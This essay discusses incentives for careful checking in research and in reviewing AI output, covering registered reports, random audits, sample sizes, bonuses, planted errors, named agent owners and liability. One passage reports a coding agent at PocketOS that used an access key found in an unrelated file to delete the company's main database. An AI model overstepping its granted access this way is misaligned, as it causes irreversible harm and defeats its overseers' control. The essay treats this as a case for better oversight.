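Journals can remove the advantage of false positives by deciding what to publish before anyone knows the results. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods first. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results.

If every journal in Smaldino and McElreath's model worked this way, each study would lead to one paper. A lab that cut its effort from 75 to 10 would still publish more papers, but 28 per cent more instead of more than three times as many. Reviewers would also see the plan while there was still time to insist on a larger sample.

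*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. Such a large gap suggests that the format lets many negative results into print. The gap doesn't show how many ordinary papers were wrong, because many registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format when they are unsure what they will find. Registered reports also suit experiments better than open-ended exploration, and reviewing them takes as much expertise as reviewing ordinary papers.

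Funders can also pay for replication, so that researchers don't harm their own careers by checking other people's work. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from the prestigious journals *Nature* and *Science*, generally with much larger samples. They found a significant effect in the same direction as the original in 13 cases. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, but eight failures out of 21 are a good reason not to treat a journal's name as a substitute for checking.

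As the model shows, paying for more replications may not change how people work if careers still depend on the number of papers. A funder could instead use replication to judge applicants' records, perhaps by picking one paper at random from each finalist's list and paying another team to repeat the study. In the model, a paper from the lab with an effort of 75 is true 64 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the lab with an effort of 10. Replicating one paper gives only weak evidence about a lab, but the result tends to favour the more careful lab, whereas counting papers favours the less careful one.

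Repeating three years of measurements at forty pumping stations would cost too much for this purpose. The funder could still have someone rerun the analysis from the published data and visit two or three stations to check the readings. The engineer who published her measurements would pass easily if her work was sound. An applicant who had kept his data to himself would have to explain why, so publishing data would become an advantage.

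A partial lottery is one way to deal with luck in grant decisions. Reviewers reject weak proposals and fund outstanding ones, and the funder draws lots among those in between. Several funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy, have used partial lotteries. Near the cut-off in the Dutch programme, the outcome was already close to a lottery, but winners could present their grants as proof of merit. If later panels knew that an applicant had won a draw, they would have less reason to be impressed.

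A draw might also discourage losers less. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that people with good proposals don't give up. An applicant who learns that her proposal was good enough for the draw gets much the same message. There is still little evidence on whether projects chosen by a draw turn out better or worse than those a panel would have picked.

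A lottery doesn't make research more careful, because a sound plan and a merely plausible one have the same chance once both are in the draw. It also rewards people for entering often. A researcher who uses AI to write ten acceptable proposals gets ten times as many entries as someone who spends the same month working out one good idea, so a funder that uses a lottery also needs to limit applications per person.

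## Arrangements that make checking worthwhile

Registered reports and lotteries change what researchers gain from careful work. An employer can similarly change the incentives of people who review AI output, by penalising skipped checks or rewarding completed ones. It can also test whether the checks are needed.

### Random audits

Suppose the water company hires freelance reviewers to check short AI-written reports. A careful check takes $40 worth of a reviewer's time, and 10 per cent of the reports contain an error. An engineer audits some of the approved reports, and a reviewer who approved a faulty one loses $2,000 in bonuses and future work. If the engineer audits a share *a* of the reports, skipping the check costs the reviewer on average

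0.10 × *a* × $2,000 = $200*a*

per report. This reaches $40 when *a* is 0.2, so checking pays once the company audits at least 20 per cent of the reports.

The calculation assumes that careful checks and audits both reveal every error, and that the engineer picks reports at random after the reviewers have approved them. It also assumes reviewers know both rates and care only about their average earnings. If checks and audits each catch 80 per cent of errors independently, the company has to audit about 31 per cent of reports. A reviewer who takes pride in her work may need far fewer audits. Few employers could take $2,000 from an ordinary employee for one mistake, so staff would need more frequent audits or more to lose in bonuses and promotion.

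*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that must protect personal data. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and notices a defect in an inspected safeguard 80 per cent of the time. One audit therefore has a 32 per cent chance of finding a given defect, and three audits have a 69 per cent chance. The formula multiplies the share inspected by the detection rate, so raising either by a quarter has the same effect. The book concludes that better detection matters more than extra auditors, but by this formula it is the better choice only when it costs less, as it may with automated checks.

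Heavier penalties can replace some audits, since doubling the reviewer's loss to $4,000 halves the audit rate needed to make checking worthwhile for her. This can fail if auditors decide for themselves how often to audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses a "paradox of penalties" from the theory of inspections, in which auditors respond to higher penalties by auditing less because they expect to find less, and people break the rules as often as before. The water company can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance and having a computer randomly select the reports to audit.

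Reports drawn for checking should include some that nobody considers suspicious. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main US food-aid programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary reviews of other cases raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, adding ordinary reviews raised the number from 21 to 27.

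### What a clean sample proves

A company can also use random samples to decide whether a tool needs routine checking. If a tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the probability of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen items is 0.98ⁿ, which falls just below 5 per cent when *n* is 149. If an expert checks 149 random items and finds no errors, the company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 per cent.

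Good tools often fail this test. A tool with a 1 per cent error rate has only a 22 per cent chance of producing a sample with no errors. A company that wants to allow one error needs a larger sample of 236 items, and it should choose that size before it sees any results. Otherwise it can keep adding items until it gets the result it wants.

The confidence depends on choosing the sample at random. Suppose the AI gets 20 per cent of assessments wrong for stations built before 1960, which make up 15 per cent of the total, and none wrong for newer ones, so its overall error rate is 3 per cent. A planner who picks 149 modern stations because their drawings are easy to find will get a clean sample every time. A random sample of the same size would contain about 22 old stations and would include at least one error 99 per cent of the time.

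How much a clean sample shows also depends on the auditor's knowledge. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught only 31 per cent of the hardest errors. If an auditor with that catch rate finds nothing in 149 items, the true error rate could still be as high as 6.5 per cent. If nobody knows the auditor's catch rate, a clean sample is weak evidence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office audited Horizon's figures, but the audit was defective, and false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches.

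Assessing 149 pumping stations at three days each would take an engineer about two years. That effort is worthwhile for a tool that will assess thousands of stations, but not for a company that has only forty. A small company could compare the AI's answers with assessments its engineers have already made, or share the work with other water companies. It would need a new sample whenever the supplier changed the tool substantially, as an employer would for a hiring screen.

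### Paying people to check

Huang and colleagues add a reward for checking to their model of the staff engineer. The company must be able to observe his effort, for example from a record of which drawings he opened. It then pays him *γs*, where *s* is his checking effort and *γ* is 0.2 in their example. The reward does not depend on how many errors he finds.

With their default numbers, the reward has these effects on the company's payoff, after subtracting what it pays out:

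| Engineer | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Middling speed, weak checker (*α* = 0.3) | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Middling speed, skilled checker (*α* = 1) | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Fast, weak checker (*α* = 0.3) | 7.2 | 6.9 |

With the reward, the weak checker of medium speed raises his effort from half of the maximum to three-quarters and catches 31 per cent of the AI's errors instead of 23. The company still gets slightly less from him than the 6.75 it got before he had AI. Most of the skilled checker's reward pays for effort he would have made anyway. The fast engineer used to do the job himself, but he can earn the reward only by delegating, so he now hands the job to the AI and the success rate falls.

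Paying employees more for success can also leave the company worse off. Huang and colleagues consider moving one unit of the company's gain from each success to the employee. An engineer who never checks goes back to doing the job himself if the effort of manual work is set at 1.45, which raises the company's payoff from 4.9 to 6.3. If that effort is set at 2.5, he continues to pass on unchecked output and the company pays him more for it. The skilled checker checks a little more, but the company's payoff from him falls from 8.5 to 7.8 because the bonus exceeds the value of the extra checking. A better AI can also lower quality, as when the fast engineer stopped working by hand once the AI's success rate reached 70 per cent.

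Fahn and Li propose that catching a subtle error or challenging a plausible but wrong conclusion should help people win promotion. They would reward results because an engineer can open every drawing without thinking about any of them. Their proposal requires a manager who can tell a subtle error from a trivial objection. It is also unfair to a reviewer whose colleagues send her good drafts, unless the company accounts for how many errors there were to find.

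Experiments give only modest support for bonuses. Beck and colleagues offered a small bonus, which made no meaningful difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not make raters more accurate overall or reduce their over-reliance on AI, though it seemed to help on harder examples. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) had more success with bonuses aimed at cases where human judgement adds most. But people found the work more demanding, completed fewer tasks, and sometimes relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better. A bonus can encourage more effort from someone who knows what to look for, but an employer must first find or train that person.

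### Planted errors

Rewards for accuracy become less effective as AI improves. If only 1 per cent of the water company's reports contained an error, the reviewer would lose an average of $20 by skipping a check, even if the engineer audited every report. Checking would cost her $40, so she would never do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox", according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A company may respond by relying entirely on the AI, or even by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

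Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the pay needed to maintain a given level of checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. With a simple bonus for each correct item, it grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, so errors ten times as rare require at least ten times the pay. Spot checks of the finished work do not solve the problem, because almost all of it is correct whether or not anyone read it.

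Their solution is to plant errors. The company secretly puts a known error into a small share *ρ* of the items and pays a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer corrects. She chooses her effort *e* so that

*ρ* × value of *b* × extra detection from a little more effort = cost of that effort.

This condition does not depend on the AI's own error rate. If the water company plants errors in 5 per cent of its reports and pays $800 for each one caught, a careful check earns the reviewer an average of $40, which just covers her time however good the AI is. Yin and colleagues tested the method on real survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers who behaved as the theory predicts.

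For years, airports have tested screeners with planted threats. A system called threat image projection adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. This also addresses a problem of attention, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1 per cent of the images contained a target as when half did.

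Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers planted 50 extra images that all contained one, and false alarms remained rare. When the students looked for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the planted images. So a reviewer used to finding planted arithmetic slips may still overlook a missing vibration calculation.

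Planted cases can also make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Chen and Howe asked volunteers to find targets in simplified images that stood in for mammograms. They compared planted cases with having two people read every image, keeping each reader's workload the same. Planted cases led to more correct detections but also more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Because the comparison was with a second reader, it doesn't show that planted cases are useless where only one person reads each item.

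Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports how 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 such images. About a third looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The airport's screeners caught 88 per cent of planted threats, but they might do worse with real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine AI mistakes that people have already corrected, which are harder to recognise as plants.

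The people who run the tests may have an interest in good results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that nearly 14 per cent of American airports submitted no data on planted images in the 2013 fiscal year. In a separate programme, testers tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Screeners at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor ran these tests than they had when local staff did, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. The water company should likewise have someone outside the reviewers' department plant the errors and remove any that the reviewers miss before a report goes to a customer.

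### A named owner

When several people approve the same report, each may leave the checking to the others. If four reviewers share the $2,000 loss in the audit example, each saves only $10 by doing a $40 check, so all four will skip it. Making one reviewer answerable for the whole loss raises that reviewer's saving to the full $40.

The technology news site SiliconANGLE recommends that each AI agent have an owner, "the named person the organization calls at 2 a.m.", and a separate reviewer who examines samples of its work on a regular schedule. The owner needn't approve every action but is responsible for the agent's purpose and for what it may do.

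Such an owner has a reason to limit the damage an agent can cause, which may take less work than checking its output. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent had a problem with its login details, found another access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. An owner could have prevented this by keeping the key out of the agent's reach, without reading any of its code.

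Regulators also refuse to let organisations blame the agent. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejects the idea that AI agents are independent actors. In October 2026, Britain's data protection regulator said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely 2026, *AI agents*). Neely advises companies to name an owner for every agent now, although the regulator admits that existing law may not fit every case.

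The argument for named owners is based more on incentives than on measured results. An owner with fifty agents and no time to examine them can do little except take the blame. Owners need enough time to sample an agent's work and the authority to switch it off. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggests that giving the agent itself a job title may weaken this arrangement in companies that already list agents on their organisation charts.

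### Running the machine beside the staff

Before the water company's chief executive cuts eight engineers, she could have the AI and the engineers assess the same stations for six months. The engineers should finish each assessment before they see the AI's answer, or automation bias may lead them to agree with it. Their jobs depend on the result, which gives them a reason to judge the AI harshly, so an outside engineer should settle disagreements without knowing which answer was the AI's.

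The X-ray data that Huang and colleagues used came from a similar comparison. Thirty-three clinicians read cases with and without AI, with at least two weeks between sessions so they would not remember their answers. The clinician Huang and colleagues analysed beat the AI by only three cases out of 38. Chance could easily explain that gap, so a company needs far more cases before it decides who should leave.

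The trial delays the savings. Eight engineers cost $1.2 million a year, so six months would cost the company $600,000 if the AI turned out to be good enough. In the earlier example, cutting them too soon lost the company a net $2 million over ten years. If the trial gives the right answer, it is worth running when the chance of a mistaken cut is above about 23 per cent, because

0.23 × $2 million ≈ 0.77 × $600,000.

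If the chance is only 10 per cent, the company is better off cutting at once. A trial is also less valuable when mistakes show quickly and the company can easily rehire people.

A company that has already lost its engineers can't run this comparison or carry out its own audits, but it can hire outside engineers, who would need to examine only a sample of the work. AI reviewers can also help. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several systems review the same paper. The water company might use several AI reviewers to find wrong figures and ask the outside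 engineer to concentrate on what an assessment leaves out.

### Making the loss return

Audits inside a company do little good if the company gains from skipping checks. In the earlier example of the twenty reports, an error cost $12,000, of which the company bore $6,000 and customers bore the rest. The company would have checked only if its share had been at least $8,000.

A contract could require the company to compensate customers for the $6,000 they lose from each error. That would make checking worthwhile if customers traced every error back to the company. If they traced only one in four, the company would pay them an average of $1,500 per error on top of its own $6,000 loss, and would still do better by not checking. The contract would then need to set compensation at $8,000 or more for each traced error.

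By partially refunding the Australian government, Deloitte bore some of the loss from errors it had failed to catch. But a refund can't exceed the fee. A consultant who risks only a $20,000 fee has much less reason to check a pumping-station assessment than one who must also cover the developer's losses on 400 houses. A small firm may not have the money to cover such losses, even if its contract requires it to.

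Courts and tribunals can also put the loss back on whoever failed to check. *Evaluation Blindness* reports that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after travelling, which the airline did not allow. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court penalised a lawyer whose brief cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. In both cases the error was easy to prove and trace. But when a floor cracks ten years after an assessment, the injured party may struggle to show who should have caught the mistake.

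Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to check. If the company in the example pays the same premium whether or not it checks, and the insurer covers every error, it makes more money from twenty unchecked reports than from eight checked ones. If the insurer charges the expected loss of $1,800 for each unchecked report, checking becomes more profitable again. The insurer then has a reason to audit the company and test its tools. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring AI's results to become a valuable business, and want liability rules that make companies bear the risk of rare disasters. But insurers have little claims history for new tools, and a premium based on a bad guess may reward the wrong companies.

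### When to skip the check

Sometimes errors cost less than preventing them. In the example of the short reports, each uncaught error might cost the water company $2,000 and each audit $100, on top of what it pays for the reviewers' time. As errors become rarer, the company has to audit more often to keep the reviewers checking.

| Error rate | Share of reports to audit | Cost of checks and audits per report | Expected loss per report without checks |
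|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $60 | $200 |
| 5% | 40% | $80 | $100 |
| 3% | 67% | $107 | $60 |
| 1% | Over 100%, so impossible | — | $20 |

With these figures, checking is worth its cost only when the error rate is above about 4 per cent. Below 2 per cent, even a conscientious reviewer who needs no audits costs more than the errors she prevents. For example, at an error rate of 1 per cent, checking 10,000 reports costs $400,000 and prevents $200,000 of losses. A random sample of 149 reports with no errors would therefore be good grounds for dropping the routine check. Planted errors could keep reviewers working carefully at that error rate, but their checking would still cost more than the losses it prevented.

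A company that stops checking AI output should also remove the sign-off that implies someone checked it. If a reviewer misses most of the errors planted to test her, her approval costs money and misleads the next reader.

A company that looks only at the average cost of an error can overlook a rare disaster. If one report in 10,000 leads to a $5 million loss, that adds $500 to the expected cost of each report, so a $40 check that would prevent it is worth paying for. A sample of 149 reports would almost certainly include no such error. The company would have to check about 30,000 reports and find none to be 95 per cent sure that such errors were rarer than one in 10,000.

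An organisation can avoid paying for checks on every report if it knows which ones could do serious harm. It might have an engineer check every report about a load-bearing floor and send out reports about office supplies unread. Bastani and Cachon's work also gives a reason to prefer an AI with predictable weaknesses, because people know which of its outputs to check, over one that is equally unlikely to fail at any task.
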